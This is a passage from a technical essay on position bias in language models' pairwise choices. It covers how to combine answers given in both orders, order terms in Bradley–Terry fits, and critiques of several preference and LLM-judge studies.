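If the product with the added sentence always came first, GPT-4o would seem to pay 7% extra for a printed serial number. If it always came second, the claim about 1,000 customers would seem to have no effect. The strong claims matter in both positions, but the expert recommendation is worth almost twice as much when its product comes first.

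The claim about 1,000 customers did have an effect. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the claim in 70% of trials across both orders. Even if it always chose that product when it came first, it must have chosen it at least 40% of the time when it came second. Without any added sentence, GPT-4o almost never chose the second product, so the claim raised the second product's share from near zero to 40% or more. That share was still no higher than 50%, so comparing it with an even split would miss the effect. When an experimenter has only one order, the right comparison is with the share for a product in the same position without the claim.

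The difference between positions can be much larger than it is for GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model by TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When two identical products had the same price, Jev picked the first one in every trial. The claim that a pair of headphones was the top seller, with over 100,000 customers, was worth more than 26% of the price when those headphones came first and 4.2% when they came second.

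In the most extreme case, position completely hid the effect of improving a product's image. When Buecheler and colleagues had a model rate images one at a time, it gave the improved image a slightly higher score. But when they showed it both products in a single screenshot at equal prices, it chose the first one in every trial. Even with a price difference of 30%, it picked the first product 78% of the time.

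## Asking in both orders and combining the answers

An experimenter who asks in both orders can separate d from b, but still has to decide how to divide a fixed number of requests between the two orders and how to combine the answers. Some common ways of combining them distort the estimated preference even when each order gets the same number of requests.

### Assigning the orders

The most thorough design shows every pair in both orders, with the same number of requests in each. Another picks a new random order for every request. A third uses fewer requests by showing most pairs in a single order and only a subset in both. The experimenter uses that subset to estimate b for the rest.

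Suppose a model has no preference between x and y but picks the first-listed option 80% of the time, and we can make ten requests for the pair. The table shows the share of answers that are x. The typical error is the standard deviation of that share.

| Order of the ten requests | Average share for x | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| x always first | 80% | 13 points |
| One random order, kept for all ten | 50% | 33 points |
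| New random order for each request | 50% | 16 points |
| Five requests in each order | 50% | 13 points |

If each of ten requests uses a new random order, x comes first five times on average, but sometimes three or seven times. Each extra first place adds 0.6 expected wins for x, because the model picks x 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The balanced design removes this noise by putting x first exactly five times. About 16 randomly ordered requests give the same precision as ten balanced ones.

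The extra noise matters when someone interprets the result for a single pair. With random orders, at least eight of the ten answers pick the same option 11% of the time, which could look like a clear preference. With five requests in each order, this happens 4% of the time.

If the model picks x with probability p when it comes first and q when it comes second, random ordering adds ((p − q)/2)²/n to the variance of x's share over n requests. When p and q are ten points apart, the increase is about 1%, so random ordering barely increases the variance for a model with a weak bias.

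An experimenter who recorded the orders can also remove most of the added noise afterwards by calculating x's share separately for each order and averaging the two shares. This fails if every request for a pair used the same order, which happens for one pair in 512 with ten requests per pair, but for half of the pairs with two.

Asking about only a subset of pairs in both orders works if b is the same for every pair, because that subset can then be used to estimate b. With one answer per order, the chance of "first twice" is s(d + b) × (1 − s(d − b)), and the chance of "second twice" is (1 − s(d + b)) × s(d − b). Dividing the first chance by the second gives e^(2b), whatever the value of d. So b is approximately half the natural logarithm of the number of "first twice" results divided by the number of "second twice" results.

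If 100 swapped pairs produce 24 "first twice" and 6 "second twice" results, b is about 0.69, with a standard error of ½√(1/24 + 1/6), or 0.23. The experimenter can then subtract b from the log-odds of every pair that appeared in only one order. All of those pairs share the same error in b, and an error of 0.23 would make an even choice look like a 56% preference.

### What averaging does to a preference

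The simplest way to combine the two orders is to pool the answers, which gives x a share of (p + q)/2. In the choice model, p is s(d + b) and q is s(d − b).

Averaging keeps the direction of the preference. The logistic function satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so when d is 0 the two probabilities add up to 1 and their mean is 50%. Both probabilities rise with d, so the mean is above 50% when d is positive and below 50% when d is negative, however large b is.

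But averaging understates the preference. With a preference gap of d = 1 and an order bonus of b = 2, the model picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% when it comes second. The mean is 61%, or a gap of 0.45 on the log-odds scale. Without the order bonus, the model would pick x 73% of the time.

Cai and colleagues derive the exact size of the loss. Let u be the difference between the shares that x and y would receive without any order effect, and let t be the model's net preference for the first place when the options are equally good. Averaging multiplies the distance of x's share from 50% by

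(1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²).

In the example, u is 0.46 and t is 0.76, so the factor is 0.48 and a lead of 23 points shrinks to 11. The table shows the gap that an experimenter would calculate from averaged answers.

| True gap d | Apparent gap, b = 1 | Apparent gap, b = 2 | Apparent gap, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.09 |

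Small gaps shrink to a nearly constant fraction of their size, about 0.42 when b is 2, and very large gaps shrink by a nearly constant amount, about 1.3 for the same b. Weak preferences therefore shrink the most in proportion to their size.

This distorts comparisons between models. If two models both have a gap of 1, but the first has an order bonus of 1 and the second has an order bonus of 3, averaging their answers gives estimated gaps of 0.80 and 0.20. An experimenter would conclude that the first model cares four times as much about the outcome, although the models differ only in position bias.

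Averaging also affects utilities. Suppose three items have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and b is 2. After averaging, neighbouring items appear to be 0.45 apart, but the top and bottom items appear to be 1.05 apart, not the 0.90 that the two smaller gaps add up to. No set of three utilities reproduces these gaps exactly. Cai and colleagues prove that this is true for almost any set of scores when b is not zero and the data include three items compared with one another, though they add that the best fit may still be close. When b is small, or the gaps cover a narrow range, averaging mostly rescales the utilities and leaves the ranking intact.

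Averaging the log-odds from the two orders avoids the distortion. In the example they are 3 and −1, and their mean is 1, the true gap. This is exact for any b, but it works only if both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. If the experimenter estimates the probability by asking ten times with x first, the model picks x all ten times in 62% of experiments, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

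A common fix adds half an answer to each count, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 against 0.5, with log-odds of 3.04. This happens to be close to the true value here. But ten answers can never give more than 3.04, even if the model would pick x 999 times in 1,000, and 100 answers can never give more than 5.3. The estimate of a strong preference therefore depends on the number of requests. If the provider supplies the probabilities of the two letters and the model answers without reasoning first, using those probabilities avoids the problem.

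At low temperature, neither kind of averaging helps much when b is larger than d. At temperature 0.2, the example's log-odds become 15 and −5, so the model picks x every time when x comes first and 0.7% of the time when it comes second, for a mean of 50.3%. Detecting the preference would take more than 2,000 requests, compared with about 80 at temperature 1, and at temperature 0 it is undetectable.

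### When the order bonus differs between pairs

Yin and colleagues found that the sign of b depended on the quality of the options, so using a single b for a whole experiment is often a poor approximation. The effect of this approximation depends on the experiment's design.

If the experimenter asks about every pair in both orders, averaging the two shares still gets the direction of each preference right, because the symmetry argument applies to each pair separately. This holds even if the order changes how the model weighs the content. The log-odds of choosing an option in the two orders can always be written as d + b and d − b, where d is their mean, and the option's average share is above 50% exactly when d is positive.

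But the amount of shrinkage now varies from pair to pair. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y, and y is worth 1 more than z. If b is 1 for the first two pairs but 3 for x against z, the averaged shares are 69% for x over y, 69% for y over z and only 63% for x over z. The model seems to prefer x to z less strongly than x to y, although the true gap between x and z is twice as large.

This result violates strong stochastic transitivity, the rule Chawla and colleagues used to test whether one fixed score per item could explain their models' choices. If the order bias b is constant, averaging over both orders cannot cause a violation, because the apparent gap always grows with the true gap d. If b varies, averaging can cause one even when d is consistent. This could explain some of the violations in their pooled data. It cannot explain a complete cycle, such as GPT-OSS 20B choosing person A over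 B, B over C and C over A, because averaging doesn't change which item in a pair is preferred.

Designs that swap only a subset of pairs have a worse problem when b varies between pairs. If b is 2 for half of the pairs and −2 for the other half, the two kinds of flip will balance and the estimated b will be near zero. Every pair shown in only one order will then be off by 2 in one direction or the other. A high flip rate is a warning sign, even when the flips split evenly. Experimenters can also estimate b separately for groups of pairs, such as good and poor options, and check whether the estimates agree. The swapped pairs should be a random sample of all pairs, because a subset of easy pairs contains few flips and may have a different b.

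### When the two answers disagree

Many experimenters ask once in each order and then need a rule for the pairs where the model's choice changes. With d = 1 and b = 2, the model picks x in both orders 26% of the time and y in both orders 3%. It picks whichever option is listed first in both orders 70% of the time, and whichever is listed second 1%. The table shows how different rules handle this pair.

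| Rule for a changed answer | Result for x | Requests per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each option | 61% | 2 |
| Call it a tie | 26% wins, 3% losses, 71% ties | 2 |
| Discard the pair | 88% of what remains | 2 |
| Repeat both orders until they agree | 88% | 6.9 on average |
| Third request in a random order | 69% | 2.7 on average |
| Third request with x first | 93% | 2.7 on average |
| Third request with y first | 45% | 2.7 on average |

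Giving each option half a win when the two orders disagree is the same as averaging the two results, so it keeps the direction of the preference but shrinks its strength. Wang and colleagues used a version of this rule in 2023, when they had judges score the answers in both orders and averaged the scores.

Discarding answers that change with the order has the opposite effect. The odds of x against y among the remaining answers are e^(2d), so discarding removes the order bonus b but doubles the gap on the log-odds scale. A preference that should give 73% then gives 88%. For a pair with many repeats, halving the log-odds of the remaining answers recovers d.

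This correction does not apply when the experimenter discards whole pairs from a large set, because the pairs differ in d and this rule drops the closest ones most often. The judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs will then be higher than on the full set. In the example, only 29% of the data would remain, so a paper that uses this rule should report how many pairs it dropped.

Repeating both orders until the answers agree produces the same exaggeration as discarding, with more requests. At temperature 0 it may never finish.

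A single tie-breaking request can bring the position bias back. If the program always lists x first in the third request, x wins 93% of the time, but if it always lists y first, x wins 45% of the time and the model appears to prefer y. A tie-breaker should use a random order, or come from a person or a different judge.

Calling the pair a tie makes sense when ties are possible and the goal is to label each pair, but a large comparison of strategies shows that it is a poor choice when every pair has a winner.

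### Swapping on ordinary and adversarial pairs

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested nine ways of reducing the biases of five models used as judges, querying them at temperature 0.1 between April and June 2025. (Shi and colleagues' 2024 paper is a different study with the same main title.) One strategy was to ask in both orders, keep the verdict if it was the same both times, and otherwise record a tie.

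The tests used 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often the judges matched the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
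| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

On MT-Bench, swapping improved Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.7 points, but this gain was no longer significant after correction for the 20 comparisons that Soumik made. The other gains were smaller and not statistically significant. On LLMBar, swapping made every judge worse, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were significant after correction.

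Soumik writes that swapping lowers scores on LLMBar by 3 to 13 points, but the results show losses of 1.5 to 11.1 points for swapping alone. The 13-point loss came from Llama under a combined strategy that added a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap.

The difference between the benchmarks comes largely from the tie rule. Human raters called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while Flash, asked in one order, called 4% a tie. Asking in both orders raised Flash's share of ties to 13%. This made 31 of its verdicts correct and 12 wrong, so the pairs on which it changed its answer tended to be ones that people also found close.

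Every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so a tie always counts as an error. On pairs where a judge changes its answer when the order is swapped, a single request would be right about half the time, but all of them count as errors under the tie rule. If GPT-4o's changed verdicts were evenly split between the two orders, its 11-point loss means that it changed its answer on roughly 22% of the pairs.

Soumik concludes that users should avoid swapping on adversarial data, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that they should not turn disagreements into ties when ties cannot be correct. Giving each option half credit when the two orders disagree would have scored the judges at their average accuracy over both orders, with no systematic loss. Soumik did not test averaging, discarding or asking again.

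Soumik also describes position bias as negligible in all five judges, because none favoured one position by more than 4 points on 50 pairs of identical answers. This is weak evidence, since the judges could call a tie, the obvious response to two identical texts. On the MT-Bench pairs, where the answers differed, swapping raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83, so its verdicts did depend on the order.

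### Fitting an order term

When an experiment compares many options with one another, fitting a Bradley–Terry model with Davidson and Beaver's order term can estimate all the gaps and the order bonus together. The term multiplies the odds of choosing the first-listed option by a constant, e^b in the notation here. Sports statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage.

The fit needs only ordinary logistic regression. Each answer is one row, with an outcome of 1 if the model chose the first-listed option and 0 if it chose the second. Each option has a column containing 1 when the option comes first, −1 when it comes second and 0 when it is absent. The regression's coefficients are the options' scores and its intercept is b. One score has to be fixed at zero, since only differences between scores affect the choice.

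If the model is right, the fitted scores avoid the shrinkage that averaging causes. The regression also combines information across pairs, so a pair with ten identical answers no longer produces an infinite gap, as long as the options also appear in less one-sided pairs. Answers about the same pair tend to be similar, so the standard errors should be clustered by pair.

The ranking of five items in the previous section came entirely from a model that picks the first option 80% of the time. The fitted utilities ran from 1.21 to −1.21 without the extra term b. Adding it makes all five utilities zero and gives b = 1.39, which reproduces the 80% in every pair.

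That experiment never showed a pair in both orders, so swapped pairs are not strictly necessary to estimate b. The exact condition, given by Cai and colleagues, is that the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through other options, and include at least one closed loop whose order signs do not cancel.

A loop starts at one option and moves through the comparisons until it returns to that option. Each step from a first-listed option to a second-listed one counts as +1, and each step in the other direction counts as −1. If an experiment showed x before y, y before z and x before z, the loop from x to y to z and back to x has a sum of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The sum is not zero, so the data identify b. A pair shown in both orders forms a two-step loop with a sum of 2.

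Two common designs fail this test:

- Every candidate faces the same baseline answer, and the baseline always comes second. There are no loops at all, and any order bonus looks like a weaker baseline.
- Every comparison sets an answer from a new system against one from an old system, with the new one always first. Every loop alternates between +1 and −1, so its sum is zero, and the order bonus looks like an improvement.

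More data from the same design will not solve the problem. Swapping a single pair satisfies the condition in either case, but the resulting estimate will be very imprecise.

Meeting the condition without swapped pairs also relies more on the regression's assumptions. With x, y and z in list order, the regression infers b from how far the three gaps are from adding up. A real cycle in the language model's preferences, or a b that differs between pairs, would produce the same mismatch. Swapped pairs measure b directly and depend much less on the scores being right.

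Even when the parameters are identified, their estimates may not be finite. If a model always picks the first option, the estimate of the intercept b grows without limit, and the software returns a very large number or a warning. The experimenter learns that b is large but not how large. A mild penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates finite.

### Order terms fitted to real judges

In DIAL, Cai and colleagues apply this regression to each judge, find the preferences the judges share, and adjust them with a small number of human comparisons. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, presenting every pair in both orders.

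To test whether the order term still works with unbalanced data, they took five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2, and compared a balanced set of judgments with a one-sided set in which only 5% were swapped. A harder version added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. They measured how well each method predicted held-out human choices, averaged over up to 50 random splits of the data.

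The versions with an order term remained stable in all three conditions and on all three benchmarks. A Bradley–Terry model that pooled all the judges and ignored order became much worse on the one-sided data. Adding the artificial judges made it worse still and harmed a version of DIAL without the order term.

This is good evidence that a small swapped subset can be enough, which makes sense statistically because each judge has only one b to estimate. But the result covers only rankings of a few chatbots (20 on one benchmark and five or six on the others), where errors in individual pairs can average out. It does not show that 5% is enough to correct any particular pair, which would require b to be nearly constant across pairs.

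*BayesJudge* fits a similar position term, β, to three judges that compared summaries from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The judges saw each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and could call a tie. The paper reports β as −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means a bias towards the summary shown second.

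These numbers must be doubled to put them on the same scale as b. In this model, the position term raises one option's weight by β and lowers the other's by β, so it changes the log-odds between them by 2β. The allowance for ties does not affect this conversion, because it cancels out of the odds of one summary against the other.

The paper also counts, for each judge, the pairs on which the judge picked whichever summary came first in both orders, and the pairs on which the judge picked whichever came second in both orders. Half the logarithm of the ratio of these two counts gives another estimate of b, as an independent check.

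| Judge | β | b = 2β | First twice | Second twice | b from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 |

The close match for GPT-4o-mini confirms the conversion. A b of −1.14 means that, with no tie, GPT-4o-mini would pick the first of two equally good summaries 24% of the time. The two estimates for Haiku differ by more than 1, but both mean that it would almost never pick the first. The estimate from the counts depends on a single pair, and one more such pair would have moved it to −2.99.

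*BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek as effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty range for its β includes zero, but the counts suggest a small bias. If its flips were equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur about once in 200 experiments, although pairs that share summaries are not fully independent. All three judges' position terms are negative, so any cancellation when their verdicts are combined must come from swapping the order, not from opposing position effects among the judges, as the paper claims.

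Haiku's result here differs sharply from its result in the pairwiseLLM experiment, where its flips went in both directions, so an order term fitted on one task may be wrong for another.

Temperature 0 also changes the meaning of b. The judge gives essentially the same answer each time, so the randomness in the fitted model represents differences between pairs that the scores do not capture, not the judge's uncertainty about a pair. The fitted b measures how often position decides the verdict on pairs like these, and its size depends on how close the pairs are. It is not the position bonus in the judge's letter probabilities.

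### Counterbalancing in preference studies

Recent preference studies tend to balance the order of the options and pool the answers, without fitting an order term. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025. Chawla and colleagues use a more thorough version, with four datasets of 50 items each, which gives 1,225 pairs per dataset. They present each pair in two orders and four wordings, so they send each model 9,800 different prompts per dataset, and they sample the same number of answers to each prompt.

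Asking in both orders prevents an item from gaining an advantage through its position, but if a language model has a position bias, averaging its answers pulls the shares towards 50%. The statistical models fitted to the pooled answers have no order term to account for this. They do have a parameter for the probability that a language model chooses at random, which also pulls the predicted shares towards 50%. A language model with a strong position bias could therefore look like one that often chooses at random. Adding an order term would separate these explanations, and the balanced data already contain the information needed to estimate it.

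Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used counterbalancing to judge texts that models had written. They estimated seven models' utilities from pairwise choices, then offered each model an outcome it ranked high or low as a reward for writing a good essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation. Three model judges compared the resulting texts, seeing each pair in both orders. A majority vote decided the winner, and the win rates left out ties.

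The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts. When they picked a winner, the text written for the preferred reward won 51.2% of the time on average, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Leaving out ties tends to push a win rate away from 50%, so doing so is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The same procedure detected a clear difference when the prompt urged the model to make an effort, with a win rate of 76.8%. A small effect of one or two points on the judged quality of the texts remains possible.

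Showing every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options have over 3.6 million orders. Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, asked 17 models to choose among ten pieces of advice on each of 2,182 dilemmas, where each piece reflected the values of a different group of cultures. They arranged the options in a Latin square, a set of ten orders in which every option appears once in each position, and made a separate square for each of the seven subject areas.

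A Latin square balances the options' positions across many dilemmas, but the answer to any one dilemma can still depend on the order of its options. The design therefore supports claims about how often models choose Nordic advice overall (20.2% of the time on average), but not about a particular dilemma.

Rahman and Salam report negligible order effects, but their threshold is generous. They use Cramér's V to measure how far the choices depart from an even spread over the ten places, and count values below 0.10 as negligible. If a model chose one place 19% of the time and each of the others 9%, V would be exactly 0.10, so a place could receive almost twice its fair share of choices and the effect would still count as negligible. Because the square balances the places, such a bias would not create the lead for Nordic advice, but it would make the lead look smaller than it is.

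## What an even split after averaging can mean

When GPT-4o answered "A" to both versions of the question about $3,000 and a car, averaging over the two orders gave each option 50%. Every pair on which a model always picks the same place or letter produces this figure, and it has several possible explanations:

- Indifference: the model values the options equally, so d is 0 and the order breaks the tie.
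- An overridden preference: the model prefers one option, but d is smaller than the order bonus b.
- Ignored content: the model answered without weighing the options, so even a large difference between them would not have changed its answer.

The averaged data look the same in each case, but they support different conclusions about what the model values.

### The indifference hypothesis

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference when it gives the same letter in both orders. A model with no preference still has to reply "A" or "B", and always giving the same letter is one way to do so. Averaging over the two orders then gives 50%, which on this view is the correct figure.

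The paper gives three pieces of evidence. The first is a random sample of five pairs per model on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear preference. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" on all of its pairs, and Claude leaned strongly towards "B" on all of its pairs. This pattern would appear if each model used a fixed answer to mean "no preference", but also if a constant bonus for one position outweighed small preferences.

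They also found that utilities fitted to answers from both orders predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging, across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence for the hypothesis, but averaging would also improve predictions for a model that is never indifferent. Suppose x is worth 0.5 more than y and the first option gets a bonus of 1.5. When y comes first, the log-odds of choosing x are −1, so a fit to that order alone ranks y above x. Averaging the choice probabilities over both orders gives x a 57% chance of being chosen, which restores the right ranking. The better fit shows that order distorts the answers, which is true under all three explanations.

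A more direct test would use the other comparisons in the same data. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose each equally often over a third outcome, such as a kayak. An experimenter could fit the utilities without the position-locked pairs and check whether the two options in each locked pair have equal utilities. The appendix does not report this test.

Third, GPT-4o switched from the car to the money as the sum rose, which is good evidence that it did not ignore the options' content, at least for this question. But its answers at $3,000 show only that d was smaller than b, not that d was 0.

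The difference matters for the price that GPT-4o puts on a car. If the hypothesis is right, the price is $3,000. If instead the value of money to the model rises with the logarithm of the sum, and b is the same at all three sums, the three pairs of answers fit any price between about $1,700 and $5,500. Without those two assumptions, the price could be anywhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

Asking about more sums would show whether the hypothesis can be literally true. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $3,500, the averaged results would imply that the car is worth the same as three different sums. But a model that prefers more money to less can be indifferent between the car and at most one of them.

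Mazeika and colleagues also describe the answers at $3,000 as a lack of strong opinion, which is a weaker claim than indifference. That description fits the evidence better, but it also covers cases where the model has a weak preference that the order of the options overrides.

### Identical and nearly equal options

d is guaranteed to be 0 only when the two options are identical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models this choice as part of a larger experiment on investment portfolios. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and asked for "A" or "B" only. With identical portfolios, each of the five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave one of the two letters at least 96% of the time on average. Models with no reason to prefer either option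 tend to settle on one letter, as the indifference hypothesis assumes.

For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores that determine the probability of each letter, so it is possible to compare the order bonus on portfolios that differed with the bonus on identical ones. The table converts their index for identical portfolios into log-odds. Because the index is an average, the converted figures are minimums.

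| Model | b, different portfolios | Size of b, identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | at least 10.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | +1.38 | at least 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.30 | at least 4.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | at least 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.59 | at least 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | at least 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | at least 0.3 |

If b were constant, the values in the two columns would be about the same size. For most of these models, the pull towards one letter was several times stronger when the portfolios were identical. This is stronger evidence that models handle ties in a special way than anything in the appendix to *Utility Engineering*. But a prompt with two identical options is unusual, and the models may treat it differently from a close choice between a car and a sum of money. The figures for different portfolios are also averages, so positive and negative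 effects can partly cancel.

Position locks also occurred outside ties. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders for three kinds of pair. The table also shows the average size of the log-odds gap after they removed the effect of order, which corresponds to d.

| Kind of pair | Same position in both orders | Average size of d |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
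| Higher return comes with higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Nearly equal value to the model | 42% | 1.8 |

The 0% comes from 1,260 comparisons pooled across models, so these models were not ignoring the content. Buchanan and Foster's 14% comes from portfolios that differed in both return and risk. This contradicts their claim in the main text that position matters only when the portfolios are exactly the same, which would make position bias harmless.

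*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found a similar pattern with 20 options, using decision models in the style of Jev. Order mostly decided between options that the model already favoured. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. In over 90% of the cases where the answer changed, at least one of the two answers was among the three options that the model rated highest when it judged each option alone. Two answers drawn at random would meet this condition 28% of the time.

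### Fragile preferences

Yin and colleagues argue that preferences can be overridden. They sort preferences into three categories by how often the model chooses option a when both orders appear equally often.

| Category | Share for a at temperature 0 | Share for a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | about 50% | above 50% |
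| Indifference | about 50% | 50% |

In the choice formula, a preference is robust if d is larger than b, ignoring their signs, and fragile if d is smaller than b but not 0. Even a strong preference is therefore fragile if b is larger, and a tiny one is robust if the model has no order bonus.

In their example from the opening section, the preference for option b is fragile because the difference in value (0.1) is smaller than the first-place boost (0.2). If the boost were 0.05, the preference would be robust.

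Yin and colleagues named two paint colours in a prompt, without labels, and asked models to choose one. At temperature 0, all twelve combinations of model and quality tier followed position. The researchers then collected 600 answers for each pair at temperature 1, half in each order, and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve combinations. They conclude that order can make a model choose an option that it considers worse.

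The evidence is strong for three of these pairs, which had p-values below one in a million. They include Claude 3 Haiku's preference for black over hot pink (61%) and Llama 3 8B's preference for hot pink over burgundy (65%). The other five are less certain. The published p-values match one-sided tests in the direction each model leaned, and two-sided tests would leave seven significant results instead of eight.

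The twelve-out-of-twelve result also depends on how Yin and colleagues chose the pairs. From three candidate pairs in each tier, they picked one in which neither colour consistently won. The experiment therefore shows that an even split at temperature 0 can hide a preference, but not how often it does.

Yin and colleagues describe the preferences as small, partly because averaging over both orders shrinks a preference when b is large. Readers can recover the original gap from the published figures. If S is an option's share over both orders and F is the first-pick rate, the model chooses that option S + F − 50% of the time when it comes first and S − F + 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of these two shares give d and b.

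| Model and preferred colour | First-pick rate | Share over both orders | d | b | Share on content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow | 89% | 56% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Onyx over Obsidian | 21% | 56% | 0.4 | −1.4 | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Pale Linen over Oyster | 20% | 64% | 1.0 | −1.7 | 74% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Black over Hot Pink | 15% | 61% | 1.1 | −2.1 | 74% |

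These estimates are rough because each first-pick rate comes from only 100 answers. But b is larger than d in every row, which explains why the model followed position at temperature 0. Claude's preference for black over hot pink is closer to three to one than to the three to two given by averaging.

A similar experiment with résumés found significant preferences in five of twelve pairs. Claude 3 Haiku had none, and its shares were all between 49% and 51%, which counts as indifference under the three categories. But in a larger set of comparisons at temperature 1, it chose the second résumé at least 99% of the time in the two lowest quality tiers. That implies a bonus of at least 4.6 for the second position. With a bonus that large, a content gap of 1 would give the better résumé only 51% of the answers, which the binomial test could not distinguish from an even split after 600 answers. The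 category "indifference" therefore includes preferences that the test cannot detect at temperature 1 because b is very large.

### The shift from first to second place

The favoured position shifted with the quality of the options. The table gives the share of answers that went to the first option at temperature 1, from the highest quality tier to the lowest. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour experiment with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

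| Task and model | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

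The decline isn't perfectly steady, but every row starts well above 50% and ends well below it. A model that ignored the content could not produce this pattern, because the position it favored would not change with the quality of the options. These models' choices depended on the quality of both options even when order decided between them.

The shift is also hard to explain as a single fixed answer that means "no preference", since the same model would be using opposite answers for good and bad options. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a reference point learned in training, which would lead them to overrate the first option when it is above that point and underrate it when it is below. They did not test this idea, and it does not explain why some models favoured the middle option when choosing among three.

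The two accounts make different predictions for *Utility Engineering*, which includes both pleasant and terrible outcomes. If GPT-4o uses "A" to express indifference, it should answer "A" to close pairs of either kind. If the shift with quality carries over, the model should lean towards "A" for two good outcomes and towards "B" for two bad ones. The five pairs in the appendix are too few to settle this.

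### What each explanation means for fitted utilities

If the model is indifferent, 50% is the correct entry for the pair, and the fitted utilities should be equal. If the model has a preference but order overrides it, 50% is an error whose size depends on the order bias b and the temperature. At temperature 1, the experimenter can still recover the ranking by collecting enough answers. At temperature 0, the pair's own data don't show which option the model prefers, so the experimenter has to infer it from comparisons with other options.

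If the model ignored the content, the pair contains no information about its values, so entering it as a tie pulls the two utilities together without evidence that they are close. It is better to leave such pairs out and report how many there were.

Trade-off rates come from the quantities at which a model values two outcomes equally. Mazeika and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-4o would give up about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Averaging does not move the point of equal value. But when order overrides small preferences, a range of quantities around that point also averages to nearly 50%, and the data do little to show where in the range the true point lies. For the car, the range covered a factor of about three under the assumptions above. Published rates should include such a range. Without one, readers can't tell whether a rate close to one-for-one is on the correct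 side of one-for-one, and it could easily be on the wrong side.

Claims about how strongly models hold preferences face a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more confident preferences, which they interpret to mean that these models can rank a broader range of outcomes. Their measure gives a position-locked pair zero confidence. A small model with firm preferences and a large b would therefore get a low score, and part of the increase in confidence with size could come from b shrinking relative to d.

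The random variation that the utility model gives each outcome doesn't account for order effects, because it changes from one answer to the next, while an order bonus shifts every answer in a known direction. Treating the bonus as random variation makes a steady preference look inconsistent.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature, and the fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated above 0.99 across settings. This shows that the overall ranking is stable but, like their check of the option labels, provides little evidence about close pairs.

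### Varying one option in steps

The clearest test is to vary the value of one option in small steps and present each pair in both orders. Suppose a model chooses between a car and sums of money from $500 to $20,000. It switches from the car to the money at $2,000 when the money comes first, and at $4,500 when the car comes first. Between these sums, it picks whichever option comes first. If the value of money rises with its logarithm and the order bias b is constant, the model values the car at $3,000, the geometric mean of the two switching points.

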